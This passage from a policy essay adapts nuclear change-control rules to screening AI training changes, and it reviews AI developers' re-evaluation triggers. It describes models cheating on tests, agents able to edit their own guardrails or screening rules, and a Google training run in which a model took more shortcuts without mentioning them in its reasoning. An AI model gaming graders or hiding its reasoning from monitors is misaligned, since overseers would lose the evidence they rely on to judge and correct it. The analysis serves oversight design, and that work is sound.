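Both definitions describe a whole development process, so they do little to help sort individual changes. A faster data loader and a new grader can come from the same loop with the same amount of human involvement. In *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology also expects self-improvement to build up through improvements to models, tools and the software that connects them, rather than arrive in a single breakthrough. If so, a developer could cross the threshold without making any single change that a screener would recognise as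 crossing it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway improvement that people fear. The 20% rule for power plants had a similar fault. The objection is weaker against a screen, because a screen doesn't have to identify the danger itself, as a red line does. It only has to pick out the changes that deserve a closer look, and many of those can turn out to be harmless.

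A Chinese proposal sorts by autonomy. The Economic Observer, a business newspaper, published it as a column, which Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) reprinted in July. The scheme has five levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
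| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and alters the structure of a system | Limit its access to resources and submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Obtain a special licence and accept continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | Never develop it unsupervised; use the strictest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

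Separately from the levels, people would have to approve every major change before deployment.

In a plan published in December, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed sorting an AI system's actions mainly by how hard they are to reverse. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes the plan. Before the system starts a research project, human researchers would sort the actions they expect it to take into risk tiers. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. People would have to approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as changes to the training process for the next model or to the evaluations used to judge it. Creating or promoting a successor would always need human sign-off.

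Other researchers also sort changes by what they modify, as in Koch's four regimes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates improvements to a system from revisions to the procedure that updates it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends stronger safeguards for updates that reach further, last longer or can spread to other systems. For changes to evaluators or update procedures, it requires approval from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.

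These schemes would treat the same change differently. Suppose an agent that does most of a developer's research proposes a faster data loader. The developer is at level 4 of the Chinese scheme, so it needs a licence and continuous audits, however harmless the loader is. Under the British tiers, the loader can probably go ahead as routine work. If an agent with little autonomy instead adjusts a grader to match a fixed set of human scores, the Chinese scheme seems to place it at level 2, which requires only isolation and logs unless someone classifies the adjustment as a major change. Under the British tiers, the adjustment needs a written case because the grader is part of the training process.

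Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. An engineer can switch off a data filter in a minute, but a model that has already trained on the filtered data keeps the effect. *Evolutionary Safety* similarly notes that removing an unsafe source may leave later skills, workflows or successors affected. A screener would therefore have to ask whether the developer could undo the effects of a change, which gets harder as training goes on. A reversibility test does catch some actions that a list of sensitive components could miss, such as deleting the only copy of an old grader's scores.

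The most practical place to start screening an individual change is with what it touches, because a program can compare the affected files with the baseline. Autonomy is more useful for deciding how strict the whole process should be. A developer whose agents do most of the research has more reason to send doubtful cases to full evaluation, since fewer people will notice a mistake later.

### Sorting the laboratory's changes

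The example laboratory requires a full evaluation of every change to a grader, a safety test, a monitor or an agent's permissions, without first asking whether the effect is adverse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) explains that a system that can modify itself can also change its guardrails. The laboratory also requires a full evaluation of changes to the screening rules, because an agent that could edit those rules could exempt its own work.

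For all other changes, the screener asks whether the change could adversely affect what the successor learns, how the laboratory checks it or the evidence that the checks work. This raises the industry's argument of 2000 again in a harder form, because engineers often can't predict what a training change will do without a training run. If every change that needed a run went to full evaluation, few would screen out, so the laboratory lets screeners rely on a ten-minute reference run that trains a tiny model on fixed data. If answering the question would take a longer run or a new round of safety tests, the change goes to full evaluation.

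The laboratory does not follow the nuclear practice of screening out beneficial changes. A more efficient air filter in a control room is simply a better filter, but a change that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at cheating on programming tests, so a claimed improvement is not enough reason to skip the full evaluation.

Here are eleven of the month's proposals:

| Proposed change | Result | Reason |
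|---|---|---|
| Speed up the data loader, which feeds examples to the model, without altering the examples or their order | Out | The reference run gives identical errors |
| Speed up the data loader by dropping the longest examples | In | The successor would learn less from long documents |
| Store intermediate numbers with fewer digits | In | The reference run gives different errors, and only a longer run would show whether they matter |
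| Add 5,000 algebra problems from an approved source, using the approved filter | Out | The mix of data stays within the limits in the baseline |
| Add a filter that removes poor-quality conversations | In | It could also remove examples of refusing harmful requests |
| Try a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on a small model, then delete the model | Out | The experiment is isolated and leaves nothing in the successor |
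| Use the higher learning rate in the main training run | In | The rate is outside the range in the baseline |
| Correct the address of a manual in the agents' instructions | Out | The agents read the same manual as before |
| Let agents repeat a failed code check twice and accept any pass | In | A faulty change gets three chances to pass |
| Replace the model in one of two graders with a copy of the other's | In | Both graders would make the same mistakes |
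| Introduce a new grader | In | It changes what the successor learns to do |

An agent could log either of the two data loaders as "faster loading", so the screener has to look at what each one does to the examples. The two learning-rate proposals differ only in where the laboratory uses the rate. The Nuclear Energy Institute similarly let operators screen out some tests if the operators isolated the affected equipment from the rest of the plant. If the small experiment goes well, using its result in the main run is a separate change that needs its own screening.

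Allowing agents to retry a check increases the risk that a faulty change gets through. Suppose the check catches a faulty change 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. With one attempt, 10% of faulty changes get through. If agents can try three times and keep any pass, about 27% get through.

Over the whole month, the laboratory's screening gives these totals:

| Kind of change | Proposed | Screened out | Evaluated |
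|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1,200 | 1,155 | 45 |
| Data | 500 | 440 | 60 |
| Experiment settings | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Graders | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Harness | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

Grader changes make up 3% of the proposals but 30% of the evaluations. The laboratory could save time by skipping the full evaluation for grader changes that leave the scores on its 100 stored attempts unchanged. But those attempts contain only kinds of cheating that people have already caught, so unchanged scores would be little evidence of how the changed grader would score new kinds.

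Screening takes about ten minutes per change, which adds up to 333 hours a month, or the work of roughly two full-time engineers. The 200 evaluations take up all of the ten reviewers' time.

For each change it screens out, the laboratory records what changed, who screened it out and why, and the result of any reference run. A program can fill in most of this, so the laboratory has little reason to keep less detailed records for these changes than for the ones it evaluates. The records matter because screeners will make mistakes. Suppose 20 of the month's 2,000 changes need prior review, and 18 of those are among the 200 evaluated. That is nine times as many as reviewers would expect to find by picking 200 changes at random, but the other two are among the 1,800 that nobody evaluates.

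## Evaluating the rest: the questions that send a change to prior review

An evaluator asks what kind of harm each screened-in change could do, and how much, because this determines whether the operator must wait for NRC review. Before 1999, almost any possibility of harm was enough to require that review.

### Why a zero-increase standard failed

Under the old test for an "unreviewed safety question", an operator needed approval if a risk "may be increased". In draft guidance in 1997, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read "may" literally, so an operator that was unsure whether a change raised a risk needed approval. The NRC acknowledged when it proposed a new rule in 1998 that operators therefore had to prove that there could be no increase, even when they had no reason to expect one.

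Operators can rarely prove that. Suppose an operator wants to replace a pump that fails once in 10,000 starts with a newer design that hasn't failed in 2,000. The new pump is probably at least as good. But a pump that fails 15 times in 10,000 starts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 2,000 without a failure, so the operator can't rule out a higher failure rate.

The industry argued that a change should need approval only if it had a discernible effect on risk. The NRC replied that the rule's wording didn't allow this reading, and then changed the wording. It had set a very low threshold when it knew little about running reactors, and thirty years of experience and risk studies suggested that it could safely raise the threshold. The people who first licensed the plants had also sorted accidents into broad frequency classes and assumed that equipment would fail, without estimating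 how often. They could not have noticed a very small increase in risk, so it could hardly have changed their decision.

The strict standard also harmed safety. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, operators withdrew some beneficial changes once they learned that the changes would need a licence amendment.

Under the new wording, an operator needs approval if a change "would result in more than a minimal increase". An operator that merely can't rule out an increase may go ahead. In *SECY-99-054, "Plans for Final Rule"* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported "minimal" over the stricter "negligible" and welcomed the end of what it called the "zero risk" constraint, although the NRC's staff and the industry had not yet agreed what "minimal" meant. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, the staff paper the committee was discussing, conceded that nobody could tell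 "minimal" from "negligible" in practice when judging a risk without numbers. The new word therefore made the most difference where operators already had numbers.

### The eight criteria

An operator must apply each of the eight criteria separately, so it can't offset a more frequent accident by making that accident milder.

The first criterion applies when a change would increase the frequency of an accident by more than a minimal amount. For example, an operator corrects an error in a calculation and finds that the pipes carrying the reactor's cooling water will suffer more fatigue than the engineering code allows. If the operator accepts the pipes as they are, a break becomes more likely.

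The second question covers the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. An extra drain line with a shutoff valve is usually acceptable. Running the power cables of two backup pumps through the same duct would not be, because one fire could disable both.

Two further criteria cover the consequences of accidents and of malfunctions, where "consequences" means only radiation dose to the public or the plant's staff. For example, altering a ventilation system might increase the dose that control room staff receive after an accident, and removing a filter might expose people nearby to more radiation if a waste tank leaks.

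The fifth criterion covers accidents of a different type from those in the safety analysis report. A plant's report may cover the rupture of one steam generator tube but leave out the rupture of several at once because it is so unlikely. A change that made simultaneous ruptures about as likely as the accidents already in the report would need approval. A new cause doesn't make an accident already in the report a different type, though it may make that accident more frequent.

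The sixth question covers malfunctions with a different result from those already in the report. If a new pump can stop for a reason the old one couldn't, the result is still a stopped pump, which the report covers. But if an operator adds an open vent line to an emergency cooling pump, gaps could form in the water and the system might not work properly, which the report may not cover.

The seventh question concerns limits on the barriers that hold radioactive material in: the metal casing of the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Even a minimal excess requires NRC approval, as when a change would push the predicted pressure in the containment building just over its design limit. The operator also needs approval to alter the limit itself, even to make it stricter. It has plenty of freedom to make changes that stay within the limits. In one of the NRC's examples,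 a plant's report lists some pumps as delivering 700 gallons a minute, but tests show only 500. The operator can keep the pumps and correct the report if the approved analysis shows that the barriers stay within their limits at 500.

The last criterion covers departures from the report's evaluation methods, such as assuming that pipes absorb more of an earthquake's shaking than they do in the approved calculation.

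### The 10% rule

The NRC gave a numerical test only for consequences. Two ceilings apply to a calculated radiation dose, measured in rem. One is a legal limit, such as 300 rem to the thyroid for someone at the plant's boundary. The other is a guideline in the Standard Review Plan, the handbook NRC staff use to review applications, and it is lower for more likely accidents.

An increase is minimal if it is at most 10% of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit, and if the new dose stays within the guideline. For a current dose *c*, a new dose *n*, a legal limit *L* and a guideline *G*, the conditions are:

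*n* − *c* ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *c*) and *n* ≤ *G*

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1999 notice works through these cases, with all doses in rem:

| Accident | Current dose | New dose | Legal limit | 10% of the gap | Guideline | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Fuel handling | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
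| Loss of coolant, dose in the control room | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | None given | Yes |

The plant that goes from 25 to 65 rem ends up with a lower dose than the one that goes from 50 to 70, yet only the first needs approval. The rule limits the size of each increase, and 40 rem is too large. Some commenters disliked this because it can penalise improvement. An operator at 50 could go to 65 without approval, but would need approval to reach 65 if it had first cut its dose to 25.

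The NRC had also considered a flat allowance of 0.5 rem and an allowance that shrank in steps as the dose approached the limit. The flat allowance would have blocked the harmless-looking rise from 50 to 70 but let the control-room dose rise from 4 to 4.5, using up half of the remaining margin. Most commenters preferred the 10% version. A few wanted 20%, or no review until the dose reached the limit, but the NRC wanted a chance to check an operator's work before the margin was gone.

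The NRC also treats differences of about 0.1 rem as within the error of this kind of analysis. A plant already at 77 rem, above a guideline of 75, can therefore go to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2. An operator can use the 10% allowance again for its next change, so small increases can add up.

### Why the other criteria have no number

Operators already calculated doses when they applied for a licence, and the law limited those doses. Accident frequencies were neither calculated nor limited by law. A typical report instead put each accident in a frequency class, such as expected about once a year, expected once in the plant's life, or not expected at all. Moving an accident into a more frequent class is clearly more than a minimal increase, but a rise within a class can also be more than minimal.

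Travers reported that the staff had tried and failed to develop a meaningful number that would work for all accidents and malfunctions. Some commenters suggested borrowing thresholds from an NRC guide to risk calculations. The NRC declined because the guide was for changes that NRC staff would review, and because the guide dealt with severe accidents beyond those the plants had to be designed for. In the final rule, the NRC replaced "probability" of a malfunction with "likelihood" to make clear that it didn't expect a calculation.

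The industry's draft guidance offered optional numbers to operators that had suitable calculations. A rise in an accident's frequency was minimal if it was no more than 10%, or if the resulting frequency stayed below one in a million. A malfunction could become up to twice as likely and the increase would still count as minimal. Doubling the failure rate of a single valve might be harmless, but the Nuclear Energy Institute warned that doubling the failure rate of the entire reactor shutdown system would probably make some accidents more than 10% more frequent.

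The limits on barriers had no "minimal" allowance, for a different reason. The industry pointed out that engineers had already built a margin into those limits and that plants routinely ran close to them. Letting plants go slightly over would in effect have raised the limits slightly.

### The criteria applied to AI training

Each criterion has a rough equivalent for an AI developer. In the table, "safeguard" means anything the developer relies on to prevent or catch harmful behaviour, such as a monitor or a code check.

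| Nuclear criterion | AI equivalent | A change that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| An accident becomes more frequent | The model shows a known harmful behaviour more often | A data filter removes examples of refusing harmful requests |
| Equipment becomes more likely to malfunction | A safeguard becomes more likely to fail | Agents can retry a failed code check |
| An accident has worse consequences | A known failure does more harm | Agents gain permission to delete shared files, so a mistaken command destroys more |
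| A malfunction has worse consequences | The failure of a safeguard does more harm | One monitor replaces ten, so an outage leaves every training run unwatched |
| An accident of a different type becomes possible | A new kind of harmful behaviour becomes possible | Agents that could only edit code can now email outsiders |
| A malfunction can have a different result | A safeguard can fail with a new result | Agents used to stop when the monitor crashed, and now they carry on |
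| A limit on a barrier is exceeded or altered | The model exceeds a safety limit, or someone moves the limit | An engineer raises the limit on cheating from 5% to 6% |
| The operator departs from a method of evaluation | A test, grader or monitor reaches its verdicts differently | The grader skips slow tests |

The table makes the fit look better than it is. A developer has no equivalent of accident frequencies, even in broad classes. It can measure how often a model cheats on 1,000 test tasks, but that rate depends on which tasks the developer chose. If half of them offer an easy way to cheat and only one in fifty real tasks does, the test rate is a poor guide to how often the model cheats in real use. The test is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, as long as the developer keeps the tasks the same and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

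There are also few agreed limits for AI systems. The law limits the control-room dose at a nuclear plant to 5 rem. The example laboratory chose its own 5% limit on cheating, and under a 10% rule that choice also determines how much each change may increase cheating. A model that cheats 4% of the time could get worse by 0.1 percentage points under a 5% limit, but by 0.6 points under a 10% limit. The laboratory could therefore give itself six times the allowance by starting with a looser limit. Requiring prior review to alter a limit would stop the laboratory from loosening a sensible limit later, but wouldn't ensure that it set one in the first place.

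The criteria on new types of failure are the hardest to apply. A nuclear evaluator starts with the accidents listed in the safety analysis report and looks for credible ones that aren't there. The NRC excludes accidents that require several independent failures at once. Decades of work went into the list, so an accident missing from it is probably unlikely. An AI developer could start with published scenarios, such as those in Apollo Research's map of threats, but it has much less reason to think a missing scenario is unlikely.

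The NRC moved from "may" to "would" because it had learned a lot about reactors since the 1960s. An AI developer's knowledge is closer to what the NRC had at the start, which is a reason to use the stricter "may". But a developer that applied "may" to everything would send nearly every change to review, since almost any training data might have some unexpected effect. A sensible compromise would be to use "may" for changes that give agents new access or abilities, where the developer has no record to rely on, and "would" for changes whose effects it can measure.

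### Changes to the method of evaluation

The criterion on methods matters more for AI than for reactors because most of what a developer knows about a model comes from tests and monitors. Nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights the way an engineer can inspect a pump and its drawing.

Five commenters told the NRC in 1998 that it didn't need to control calculation methods, since the limits were already cautious. The NRC disagreed because it had just decided to let plants make changes freely up to their limits, which made it more important that operators keep the cautious assumptions in their calculations.

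Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current text, an operator departs from a method if it changes an element of the method, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or if it switches to another method that the NRC hasn't approved for the intended use. A result is conservative if it is closer to the limit than before, making the plant look worse. Results are essentially the same if they differ by no more than the normal error of the analysis and the difference doesn't decide whether the plant passes. An operator can compare the results by running the old and new methods on identical plant conditions.

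The rule also separates methods from inputs. Suppose an analysis allows for the error in a pressure gauge. If the operator installs a more accurate gauge and uses its smaller error, the plant improves and only an input has changed, so the other seven criteria apply. The operator could also make the predicted pressure look better by keeping the old gauge and no longer allowing for its error, but that changes the method without improving the plant, and it needs approval.

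An AI developer would have to tighten two parts of this. First, it has to compare the two graders' verdicts one by one, because similar totals don't show that the graders are essentially the same. Suppose the old grader and the new one each flag 48 of 1,000 attempts as cheating. If they agree on only 30 of those, the new grader might be missing 18 real cheats and wrongly flagging 18 legitimate attempts.

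Second, the exemption for conservative results is unsafe for a grader used in training. A more pessimistic nuclear calculation does no harm because the calculation has no effect on the plant. But a model trained against a grader that flags more cheating, and so looks more conservative, may learn to cheat in ways the grader doesn't flag. The exemption makes sense only for tests that play no part in training.

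Training can spoil a measurement, as an accident at Google in 2026 shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

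Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to cheating appeared. Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs reflected real shortcuts, there would have been 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number taken silently would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a big improvement while the problem got worse.

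The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere. The evidence for the cause is better, because the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning.

On a literal reading of the nuclear definition, Google's accident would not count as a change of method. The definition covers the framework of the calculation, and the program that counted words could have stayed the same even though the relation between the words and the behaviour changed. The AI version of the criterion therefore has to cover any training signal that acts on evidence the developer uses to judge the model. The developer also needs a second measure that training doesn't affect in the same way. Because Google also examined the solutions, it could see that the reasoning had become less informative.

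### A threshold finer than the measurement

Even with a sound method and an agreed limit, a developer may be unable to tell whether a change passes. Suppose the example laboratory tests how often a model carries out harmful requests that it should refuse. The current rate is 4% and the limit is 10%. The NRC wouldn't apply its 10% rule to a frequency like this, but an AI developer is likely to have both a number and a limit for this kind of quantity. The gap is 6 points, so the rule would let a change raise the rate by at most 0.6 points, to 4.6%.

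A nuclear operator calculates a dose, and the same inputs give the same answer every time. The laboratory has to estimate its rate from a sample of attempts, and the estimate varies by chance. The number of attempts needed for each version of the model is approximately:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning the laboratory accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if there is one. For rates of 0.04 and 0.046, the part in square brackets is about 0.0823 and the squared difference is 0.000036, so *N* is about 18,000.

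If the laboratory ran 1,000 attempts per version, as in its test for cheating, it would detect a rise from 4.0% to 4.6% only about one time in ten. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reached about 6.8%, almost halfway to the limit.

The problem gets worse as the model approaches the limit, because the allowed increase shrinks. At a rate of 9%, a change may add only 0.1 percentage points, and the laboratory would need about 1.3 million attempts per version to detect an increase that small.

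The laboratory can save some work by giving both versions the same requests and examining only those on which they behave differently. Suppose that only the new version fails on 1% of all requests, and only the old one fails on 0.4%. About 3,000 requests would then be enough to detect the difference of 0.6 percentage points. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so the two versions would probably disagree more often than this, and the laboratory would need more requests.

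The laboratory also has to decide what to do when the test finds no clear difference. The nuclear guidance lets an operator treat an increase in risk as negligible if the operator can't reasonably conclude that the risk has changed. In a nuclear plant, an engineer usually has physical reasons for that judgement. A laboratory that relied on tests alone could pass almost any change by running fewer attempts, since 50 attempts will rarely show a clear difference.

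It could instead require the change's proposer to show that the rise is probably below 0.6 points. That removes the incentive to test less, but it takes about 17,000 attempts per version even if the change has no effect. It also brings back much of the old "may be increased" standard, under which operators had to prove that a risk had not gone up.

For the example laboratory, an answer that requires less testing is to set the threshold at the smallest rise its test can reliably detect and to publish that figure with each result. This follows the NRC's treatment of 0.1 rem as calculation error. But the NRC's figure is tiny compared with most of its limits, while the laboratory's would be 2.8 points out of a gap of 6, so a single change could close nearly half the gap without anyone noticing. The laboratory therefore uses the 1,000-attempt test for most changes and saves the 18,000-attempt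 test for those that reviewers have another reason to suspect.

### From 200 evaluations to 20 reviews

Seven of the changes in the earlier screening table went on to full evaluation. The laboratory's evaluators decide them as follows:

| Proposed change | Prior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the longest examples from the training data | No | The successor is worse at long documents, but its safety scores on them hold up |
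| Store intermediate numbers with fewer digits | No | A longer run shows no detectable rise in any known failure |
| Filter out poor-quality conversations | Yes | The filter removes 30% of the examples of refusing harmful requests, and a trial model refuses less often |
| Use a higher learning rate in the main training run | No | A trial run shows no detectable rise in any known failure |
| Let agents repeat a failed code check twice | Yes | The share of faulty changes that get through rises from 10% to 27%, which is more than double |
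| Replace the model in one of two graders with a copy of the other's | Yes | The graders are no longer independent |
| Introduce a new grader | Yes | It reaches different verdicts from the old one on the same attempts |

As the first row shows, the criteria deliberately leave out product quality. The laboratory can decide for itself whether to accept a change that makes a product worse without affecting safety.

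These seven are not typical of the 200. Most evaluated changes to graders leave the verdicts essentially the same, and most changes to data have no detectable effect on safety. For each grader change, an evaluator runs the old and new versions on 500 fresh attempts and reads every attempt on which they disagree. With 20 or 30 disagreements, this fits within the allotted eight hours.

Over the month, the evaluators send 20 of the 200 changes to prior review, including all 18 evaluated changes that needed it. Of those 18, nine alter how a grader or test produces its verdicts, five make a safeguard more likely to fail, and four make a known failure more common or more harmful. The other two of the 20 would give agents access to new outside services. The evaluators can't name a failure that either would cause, but they have no experience of agents with that access, so they apply "may" and send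 both.

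## Numerical triggers for testing an AI model again

A nuclear evaluator has to work out what a change might do. AI companies and legislators have often avoided that work by using re-evaluation triggers, which are stated amounts of computing, time or measured capability after which a developer must test a model again. A trigger is easy to apply because the developer only has to check whether the model has reached the stated amount since its last full test, and nobody has to understand the changes.

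### Computing, time and capability

The simplest quantity to track is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models it is roughly:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and an outsider can check it against hardware records. But the number doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. If engineers learn to get the same model from half the operations, the next model can be much stronger without using more operations.

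Effective compute is meant to correct for this. Under the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model has *K* times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with *K* times the training compute. Suppose a model trained by a developer's old method scores 40% on a coding test with 10²⁵ training operations and would score 50% with 4 × 10²⁵. A new model trained by a better method scores 50% with 2 × 10²⁵. The developer has doubled its training compute, but effective compute has risen fourfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this kind of improvement in training methods "software efficiency".

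The result is only as precise as the test. On a coding test with 1,000 questions, a model whose true score is 50% could score anywhere from about 47% to 53% by chance. In this example, ten points correspond to a factor of four, so three points correspond to a factor of about 1.5, and the measured fourfold rise could be anywhere from 2.6-fold to sixfold. Anthropic said that how to measure effective compute is an open research question, and it kept the option of replacing that metric.

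Anthropic's definition of effective compute also applies to a model that has finished only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and from better instructions and tools. Anthropic counted months for those gains because it had no good way to measure them.

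A fixed testing schedule is hard to dispute, but the amount of progress between tests varies. Anthropic's current policy includes an illustration in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if progress is twice as fast. If a developer tested every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the normal rate and ninefold at the faster rate.

A developer can also measure capability directly, usually by combining many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the simplest version, each model has an ability *a* and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*, and the expected share of correct answers is:

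1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

A program finds the values that best fit all the known results. The developer can then compare models that were given different tests, much as an examiner can compare pupils whose exams differed but shared some questions.

A combined score can hide a rise in one dangerous skill if the others stay flat. The score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of policy revisions that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested that way can seem further below a trigger than it is.

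### Anthropic's triggers before and after February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It originally had to repeat its tests every three months. In 2024 it finished a round three days late, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

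Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic made a quick preliminary assessment of each new or existing model. It had to run comprehensive tests if effective compute had risen at least fourfold since the last model it had tested fully, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, could also order the tests at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was required.

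The company aimed to finish comprehensive tests within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below a set of capability thresholds. If they couldn't show that it was, they had to treat it as having crossed one and strengthen its safeguards.

One of these thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it didn't have to rely entirely on that judgement.

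Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December. This version has no fourfold trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model that it judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

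Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are greater. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on the review Anthropic carries out before using a model internally.

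The new timetable is stricter than the old trigger at a normal rate of progress and looser at a fast one. With the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute would rise threefold in the six months between reports, which is less than the old fourfold limit. At the doubled rate, it would rise ninefold. The 30-day rule could require an earlier report, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic concludes that a model is riskier. Under the old policy, the company could have to test a model because of a measurement, even if nobody yet suspected that the model was riskier.

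Version 3.4 also defines when Anthropic would consider AI research automated. Its models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must have accelerated dramatically. For the acceleration test, Anthropic must see or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

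Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant double the rate of progress, not double the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 addressed the case where progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its old rate. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, yet Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The company says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

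METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up shows how difficult it is to tell whether a twofold threshold has been crossed, because its range of uncertainty included values above and below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved judged the company to be moving about twice as fast. The rate of progress can also jump for reasons other than AI-led research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That increase would have nearly triggered a twofold threshold based on speed alone, long before AI led much of the research.

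If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. It also promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. In most other cases, its stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

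### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading American developers also started with multiples of effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. The range from two to six suggests nobody had much evidence for any particular number. Both companies later replaced the multiples with descriptions of when to test that require judgement.

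The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what its models can do, including significant agents that only its own staff use. It also covers updates that bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, and changes to how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean the existing safety reports no longer apply. An update that makes a model behave worse without making it more capable doesn't clearly fall under any of these categories.

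The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release. Later versions of the same model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Both companies also set thresholds for automated research. Google DeepMind's includes a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's highest level applies if models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. A developer whose rate of progress had tripled could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold but remain well below OpenAI's highest.

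### The European, Californian and New York rules

Three sets of legal rules now refer to changes in AI models, but none specifies a numerical threshold for when a developer should test its own model again.

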